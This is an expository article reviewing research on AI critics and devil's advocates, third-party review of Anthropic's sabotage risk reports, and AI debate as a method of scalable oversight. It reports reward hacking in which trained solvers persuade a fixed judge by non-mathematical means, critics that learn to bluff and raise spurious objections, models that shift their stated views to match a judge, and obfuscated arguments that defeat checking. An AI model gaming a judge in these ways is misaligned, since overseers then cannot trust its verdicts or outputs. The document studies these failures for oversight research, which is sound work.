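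With the AI, average satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, and among juniors from 4.08 to 4.96. Psychological safety, or how safe people felt speaking up, rose from 5.38 to 5.65, but this increase could be due to chance. The tasks had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the counterarguments improved the decisions. People may also be more satisfied with a decision because they have heard and dismissed an objection.

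*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes another design, meant to let the group hear junior members' own views. A member can privately send an objection to the model, which rewords it and posts it as its own opinion. The group then hears a sincere objection without learning whose it is. If nobody sends one, the model writes a counterargument.

A later study, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), compared having the model write its own counterarguments with having it pass on members' messages. The model's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere, but passing on members' messages often left participants feeling less safe and less satisfied. Sincerity may therefore be hard to preserve through an intermediary, because the objection's author has to watch the group discuss someone else's wording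 of it and can't defend it without revealing who raised it.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether groups reach the right answer. It used a hidden profile, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had with the pilots. Each of 138 three-person groups had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post, defined as the one with the most attributes rated "exceptional". Each person saw six of each candidate's ten attributes: four that everyone saw and two that only they saw. Each person's information pointed to a different candidate.

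Two-thirds of the groups had help from GPT-5, which knew neither the attributes nor the right choice. After each new message, it scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100:

- a summary, if the discussion had become hard to follow
- a nudge, if someone had said little
- a devil's advocate message, if the group was agreeing quickly without considering alternatives.

GPT-5 wrote the highest-scoring intervention if its score was above 70. In some groups everyone saw the messages, while in others each member received private ones.

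| Help from the model | Groups correct |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (32.6%) |
| Private messages | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |

The improvement is statistically significant, but we can't say how much of it came from the devil's advocate, because nearly all participants who received help also received a summary, and many received nudges. Separating these effects would require an experiment that tests each intervention on its own.

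The comparison is also harder to interpret because a group counted as correct, and earned a bonus, only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously, and their members wrote almost 60% more messages agreeing on a choice. Some of the gain may therefore come from groups in which two members already supported the right candidate and won over the third. The increase in agreement is surprising because the system was partly meant to prevent premature agreement.

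In every group, one member began with information that favoured the right candidate. Groups with such a member did much better in the pilot task. A devil's advocate is needed most when everyone starts out wrong, and this experiment did not include that situation.

Alsobay and colleagues (2025) had tested a different AI facilitator in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*. In their experiment, 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. GPT-4o got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing out the least active members, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed how often groups chose correctly. Córdova and colleagues think their own combination of interventions may explain their better result. The devil's advocate could have made the difference, but the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

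Han and Martelaro came closer to isolating what the AI critic adds. They asked 45 design students to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, one group reviewed their own work, a second followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and a third received objections from an AI agent, each written from the point of view of someone with a stake in the website. The written steps came from the agent's instructions, so the second and third groups worked with the same ideas.

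Both groups reported reconsidering their work more than the group without guidance did, and both made more improvements to their drafts. The AI agent raised more conflicting points of view than the written steps did, and the students who worked with it came up with and discarded more ideas. A good list of questions thus had some of the same effect as an artificial opponent. These results don't show whether the city's residents would have preferred the redesigned websites.

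### Attacking a system and attacking a conclusion

Critics can also examine finished work. Suppose a bank claims that its fraud filter misses fewer than 1% of fraudulent payments. A red team could attack the filter by sending it imitation frauds, or question the claim by asking how the bank counted the frauds it missed. If the bank counted only those that customers noticed and reported, the true rate could be much higher.

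These attacks test different things. One fraudulent payment that gets through shows that the filter can fail, but it doesn't disprove the claim, which allows for occasional failures. The claim could also be false even if the red team never gets a payment past the filter. Similarly, tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions is a different test from finding a mistake in the developer's argument that it is safe.

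It is easier to tell whether an attack on a system has succeeded than whether an objection to a conclusion is right. An attack has an observable result, such as whether a payment goes through, but an objection is another argument that somebody has to judge. If nobody finds an objection, the conclusion may be sound, or the critics may have lacked the skill, time or access to find a mistake.

### Models that write critiques

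In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working without them. But the models sometimes seemed able to recognise a flawed answer without being able to describe the flaw.

In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to critique computer code, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. People inserted errors into programs and described them, so that the model could train on examples with known faults. The critic caught more errors than human reviewers paid by OpenAI, but it also reported errors that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many errors as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

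Invented faults become a bigger problem as the work under review improves. Let f be the share of answers with a flaw, d the share of flawed answers in which the critic finds the flaw, and e the share of sound answers in which it invents one. Then

share of objections that are real = f × d / (f × d + (1 − f) × e)

Suppose a critic finds the flaw in 80% of flawed answers and invents one in 20% of sound answers. If half of the answers are flawed, 80% of its objections are real. If only 5% are flawed, just 17% of its objections are real, though the critic is no worse. A reviewer who sees about five false alarms for every real error may stop reading the objections, or may start changing answers that were right.

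One way to discourage false alarms is to judge a critique by the revision that follows it. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhihui Xie and colleagues rewarded a critic only when another model's revised program passed its tests. This method needs tests that can tell good programs from bad ones, and many important conclusions have no such test. Elasky and colleagues took another approach in their experiment with a proposer and a critic, and let the critic agree as well as object.

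### Reviews of a developer's risk report

Safety claims about AI systems are hard to test directly, and in 2025 the developer Anthropic had two groups of critics review one such claim. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report inside the company, and METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, reviewed it from outside.

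METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, along with other material from Anthropic. METR agreed with the overall assessment, and Anthropic published this review and a second one with the report. Neither review overturned the main conclusion, but they were useful because they let readers compare the company's argument with the views of two sets of critics.

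The evidence of changes is clearer in 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of the sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version it received on March 3. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. METR (2026) also reviewed a report on the risks of using AI to automate research and development, then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR listed the differences between its earlier and later reviews, so readers can see which of its opinions changed.

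Critics can prompt a revision by finding a mistake in the argument or just an unclear sentence. To judge the effect of a review, readers need to know whether an objection removed a piece of evidence, added a safeguard or changed the estimated risk. A review that changes nothing can also be useful if the critics had a real chance of finding a serious mistake.

That chance depends on how much information the reviewer gets. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR received five passages that the public version left out, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reading the internal review may have helped METR find weak points faster, but it also made the two reviews less independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence.

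The outside reviewers also had to trust the company on many points. They could question the steps of an argument but often could not check the facts the company supplied. After the 2025 review, they acknowledged that the process would not withstand a developer who was trying to manipulate it.

A reviewer also needs freedom to publish. The developers that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the text, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. Even so, METR did not design the project to provide robust accountability.

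### Can a model dissent sincerely?

Nemeth's experiments suggest that people respond better to sincere dissent than to assigned dissent. We can apply this distinction to a model, without settling whether it has beliefs in the human sense, by checking whether it gives the dissenting answer when nobody has assigned it a side and still gives that answer when the question is reworded.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) applied a test of this kind to 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They put each question five times to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and treated each model's most frequent answer as its view. They then reworded the questions and discarded those that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

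The models debated one another on these questions, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments from the same model, without being told that model's view, it rated the arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the other side.

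Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with people, for whom lying is hard work and often leads to more elaborate stories. A simpler possibility is that the debaters mostly shared the judge's opinions, as models with similar training often would, and won more often with their own view because the judge already held it. The weaker judge tended to choose the same side whoever argued for it, in 84.5% of verdicts on average when both debaters wrote at the same time. Arguments for the less popular side might therefore need more evidence and more attacks to have any chance. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing debates in which the debater and the judge hold opposite views.

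A model's view can also shift with its audience. Before some debates, models chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them. They often switched to the judge's side, but seldom switched when they had no description. A model that would sincerely dissent in private may therefore stop dissenting once it knows what the group thinks, even though the group needs its dissent at that point.

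For a team of models, this suggests looking for a dissenter before appointing one. A program could put the question to each model separately and choose as critic one that already disagrees. The others would have some reason to treat its disagreement as evidence, because it was not told to disagree. No experiment described here has compared such a critic with an assigned critic making the same argument. The method also fails when all the models share the same mistake, since none will disagree. The team would then need a critic with different information, or a person.

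## Judged debate, with and without the opposing side

Researchers can measure what an opponent contributes by giving judges the same kind of question and letting them hear the case for one of two answers or for both. In a 2026 experiment, people became more accurate after a debate but not after hearing a single advocate. AI judges gained from an opponent in some experiments but not in others. An opponent rewarded in training for winning can also do harm, because it may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

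### The original proposal

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debates in which two AI systems take turns making short statements. A judge picks the winner, which training rewards at the loser's expense. The debaters are supposed to narrow their dispute to something the judge can check, so the judge doesn't have to solve the problem.

Suppose an AI system claims that the 1,024 payments in a company's accounts add up to £5 million, when the true total is £4.9 million. When an opponent disputes this, the system must state a total for each half of the list. The judge checks that the two totals add up to £5 million. If they do, at least one of them is false, and the opponent, who knows the correct totals, picks a half with a false total. They repeat the process on that half. After ten rounds only one payment is left, and the judge can compare it with the receipt. The judge has done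 ten additions and read one receipt instead of 1,024.

The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. That is true of the accounts, where the false total forces the first system to misstate a payment that the opponent can find. But a falsehood that fits what the judge already believes may take one sentence to state and many pages to refute. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) develops a mathematical framework to examine when telling the truth is the better strategy.

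### Arguments too tangled to check

The opponent in this example can add up any part of the list, but an opponent facing an obfuscated argument can't tell where the false step lies. If the argument has 1,024 steps, she has to guess ten times which half contains the false step, and her chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 1,024.

No simple rule for the judge solves this problem. If the judge rules against an opponent who can't find the false step, dishonest debaters can win by making their arguments long. If the judge rejects every argument that nobody can check in full, true claims that need long arguments will lose.

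*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different game. One side breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to identify the false one. The paper's guarantee that an honest debater can win depends on assumptions that may not hold in practice. Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game in *When Debate Fails* and found misaligned incentives, even though they designed the rewards to match the theory.

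### Early experiments

In the first tests on written questions, which were about long stories, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer. In 2023, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when skilled human debaters could read the story and the judge could not.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story. According to Quanta Magazine, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time when the debaters were optimised for persuasiveness, compared with 54% in tests without a debate. Human judges did better than the model judges.

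In a consultancy, a lone advocate argues to a judge. If the advocate is wrong half the time, a judge who simply trusts it will do no better than chance. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a judge model that believed the AI arguing before it about 90% of the time. Such a judge would be right in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of cases. People make other mistakes too, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that many errors in the human consultancies of 2023 arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

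In these experiments an opponent could quote passages that the other debater left out, so the judge learned new facts about the story. This may explain much of the benefit, since debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate could lower accuracy if the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one.

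### The same answer with and without a critic

Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case, in which the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed solution. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a grid. A stronger model proposed a solution and defended it before a weaker judge. In debate, the stronger model also acted as critic, stating whether it agreed with the solution and why. The judge assessed the same solutions with and without the critic, so differences in solution quality don't affect the comparison.

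Accuracy would be a misleading score here. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who accepts everything is 70% accurate but catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Counting every wrong verdict as a mistake, the two parts are

F1(right) = 2 × right solutions accepted / (2 × right solutions accepted + mistakes)

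F1(wrong) = 2 × wrong solutions rejected / (2 × wrong solutions rejected + mistakes)

and macro-F1 is their average. The judge who accepts everything makes 30 mistakes and scores 0.82 on the first part and 0 on the second, for a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge who accepts 66 of the 70 right solutions and rejects 18 of the 30 wrong ones makes 16 mistakes. That judge scores 0.89 and 0.69, for a macro-F1 of 0.79.

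Compared with consultancy, debate changed the judges' macro-F1 by these amounts (in points out of 100):

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 28.8% | +15.7 |
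| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. The first gain depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the same judge did better in consultancy, and the gain fell to 7.3 points.

Where debate helped, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often, while rejecting right ones about as often as before. This matters if the verdicts serve as rewards, because endorsing a wrong solution teaches a model to repeat the mistake. The critic can also correct a judge that is too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject right solutions when it saw no argument. Adding the critic's first statement made it accept right solutions 33.3 percentage points more often and wrong ones 8.5 points more often.

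Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who read only that statement reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and rebuttals made no measurable difference to macro-F1. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not help. When another copy of the model independently proposed and defended its own solution, macro-F1 did not change significantly for the larger Qwen judge and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

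### When the critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separate the three successes from the two failures. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two failures, the critic was no better at this than a judge who saw only the solution. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage isn't enough on its own.

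The other condition is that the judge checks what the critic says rather than just noting that it disagrees. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, it did so at least 88% of the time in both consultancy and debate. For gpt-oss-20B the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. The critic's presence seems to have led these two judges to check less often.

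A stronger judge also gains less from the critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but barely changed in debate (0.833 to 0.837), so the gain from adding the critic fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In each pairing, the two conditions were also either both met or both unmet, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. The successes involved the most capable models, which may have been better in other ways that mattered. Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis that fits their data and suggest that developers measure both before relying on a critic.

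In the successful pairings, judges who read the critic's statement scored within three points of the critic. A developer could have done about as well by accepting the critic's verdict without a judge. The judge becomes important when the critic may have a reason to mislead, and these critics had no such reason. They lost nothing by agreeing with a correct solution, and most of their errors were approvals of wrong solutions rather than invented faults.

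### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested human judges with questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. For each question they wrote one true and one false statement. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for research into them and then concluded they weren't viable.

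The judges were not experts. Each chose a statement and rated their confidence, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The debaters had three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned statement, true or false. Altogether the researchers collected 507 judgments, spread over these two conditions and three others. The results for individual judges were:

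| What the judge experienced | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on the question | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

Debate corrected more judges than it misled. Consultancy raised the judges' confidence without improving their accuracy.

The result is less impressive than a gain of 16 points suggests. With two statements to choose from, guessing is right 50% of the time, so the debate group started below chance. If some of those judges had guessed and been unlucky, we would expect them to do better on a second attempt whatever they read in between. The percentages match 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 out of 92 is not significantly better than guessing. The difference between the groups afterwards, 57.6% for debate against 48.8% for consultancy,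 is not significant either, since it would arise by chance about one time in four in groups of this size. The experiment supports debate over consultancy, but a larger one could easily give a different estimate.

In the related-question condition, judges read a debate on one question and then answered another about the same development. For example, a judge who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners had existed might use that to answer a question about an accident in 2000. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit appeared to transfer, because accuracy was nearly the same as after a debate on the question itself. But the test for better-than-chance accuracy gave a p-value of 1.0, which is no evidence of a benefit. The difference between the two debate conditions could lie anywhere from −15 to +13 points, so their similar averages don't show that the benefit transferred either.

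Judges who were highly confident after the debate were right more often. Among people who judged debates on the same question, including those who later discussed them in groups, 61.3% were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75.0% were right, but only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. Someone supervising an AI system could therefore act on the confident verdicts and look for further evidence on the rest, though this would leave most questions open.

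### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues then gave the same debates to language models. Without any instructions about what to believe, six of the models scored as follows:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
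| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044) and the fall for Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Its accuracy also fell in consultancy, where there is no opponent, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, probably from their training data. Debate could therefore correct few errors, but it could mislead them on many questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, because a capable model defended the false statement every time. The human judges and Gemma-3-4B started with more errors to correct, but Gemma-3-4B did no better than chance after the debates. A small model may be unable to assess a stronger model's arguments.

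Many people started from mistaken beliefs, so to reproduce this in the models, the researchers told some judges to hold a false view of the subject and others a true one. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly kept the view it was given. After debate, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true view and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more open to correction, and its accuracy with the false view rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. However, the instructions told judges both to answer from their assigned view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that ignored a good argument may have been following the first instruction.

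Small models acting as judges can also be confident when they choose the wrong side. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one copy of a model explain a true answer neutrally, another defend a common misconception forcefully, and a third judge between them. They tested five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and some judges chose the misconception with high confidence. Only the false side was trying to persuade, and neither side could reply. A true answer may need an advocate as forceful as its opponent.

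### Training against a fixed judge

None of these experiments trained the debaters. The original proposal used debate as a training method, so the more important test is whether debate still works after a model has learned from thousands of verdicts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a model by having it debate itself about stories hidden from the judge, and judges became more accurate. An earlier attempt by Radhakrishnan had produced no significant improvement.

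Developers already use AI judges to train other models, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge:

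1. The model, acting as solver, writes a solution.
2. The same model, acting as critic, writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remainder. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Training then adjusts the model in both roles, while the judge never changes. The comparison condition has no critic. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results, since the method is meant for tasks that have no key. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent whose code should be maintainable as well as pass its tests. A program can run the tests, but someone or something has to judge whether the code is maintainable.

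Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, because it had learned to persuade the judge by non-mathematical means. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to it. (The judge with a macro-F1 of 0.79 in the earlier example would score 0.60.) The correlation declined steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

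At its best, the solver answered 74.7% of new problems correctly with debate and 72.6% without. Training directly on the answer key gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak with debate and declined without it. That stability makes debate more useful than the gain alone would, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

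Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, analyses debate with a geometric model of what each side knows. In that model, debate has no advantage over feedback from one AI when both debaters have identical training data. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the same AI model acted as both solver and critic, and the critic still helped. This was probably because the critic had an incentive to report mistakes that the solver had an incentive to hide.

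### What trained critics learn

The critic had to keep its critique short, with limits of up to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. But a word limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. In Agarwal and Khanna's study, most judges were least likely to make confident mistakes when each side had between 90 and 120 words.

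Even with the limit, the critic did not learn to be honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did early in training, but later it rarely did because its reward depended entirely on the judge rejecting the solution. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. A critic instructed to attack every solution ended up behaving the same way.

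The researchers also trained a critic with access to the answer key. It learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. This casts doubt on the assumption that lies are easier to refute than to defend. A critic may correctly identify a wrong answer and still fail to persuade a resistant judge, even though an invented objection succeeds.

Wells and colleagues (2026) found that a critic can mislead the judge even while the solver improves. According to Kenton and colleagues, that study trained a Qwen model on an easier set of mathematics problems. The model's solutions became more accurate, but as critic it learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were so easy for the model that it had little left to learn about solving or criticising them. Their own study used harder problems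 and more capable models, so we can't tell from comparing the two which difference mattered.

The solver can improve even when the judge is misled, because right answers only have to earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose a critic's false objections persuade the judge to reject half of the right solutions and 90% of the wrong ones. The solver then earns an average of 0.5 for a right solution and 0.1 for a wrong one. But anyone who relied on the judge's verdicts would discard half of the right solutions, so a critic that is useful in training can still be harmful as an adviser.

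Rebuttals may also help more in training than in a single verdict. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then started bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and the solutions more accurate. With the ordinary judge, a reply did not help, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found without training.

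It is less clear whether the critic has to keep learning. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, keeping the critic fixed while the solver trained gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the best, and found that a round of criticism improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. All of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. Debate training has not yet been shown to work on questions of judgment, where a judge has less to check an answer against and persuasion may count for more.

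### Systematic errors and panels of judges

A judge who always makes the same mistake is a bigger problem than one who makes occasional random mistakes. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of simple claims, and always the same ones. If a dishonest debater can base its case on any of 200 simple claims, there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. In the dispute over the accounts, a debater who knew that the judge always misread one supplier's receipts could put the false figure there.

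Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win when a debate breaks a claim into smaller ones. Voudouris and colleagues reportedly suggest that diverse juries may reduce this risk. A jury whose members all misread the evidence in the same way would be no better than one judge.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel. With human judges, majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the judges read a debate and 62.5% afterwards, or 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. Most of this improvement came from the debate, since individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

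When testing models, the researchers gave some members of each panel a true view of the subject and the rest a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting after a debate did not significantly improve accuracy. Making the copies discuss the case until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

Discussion helped only in panels of seven that mixed different models, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies it went from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. The behaviour of judges who found themselves in the minority suggests a reason. When a panel didn't have to agree, they switched sides at these rates:

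| Panel | Right judges who gave up the right answer | Wrong judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. In panels of three copies, this happened even though the minority judges who were right had reported slightly higher confidence than those who were wrong. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, although the difference between mixed and uniform panels is statistically clear only for panels of seven. The judges in mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, such as age and occupation, so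 the variety of models may not explain the whole difference.

The panels did not face the kind of debater that worries Voudouris and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for statements the researchers had written in advance, and it could neither look for claims the judges would get wrong nor learn from their verdicts. A harder test would be to train debaters against a mixed panel and check whether they find mistakes that all the judges share.
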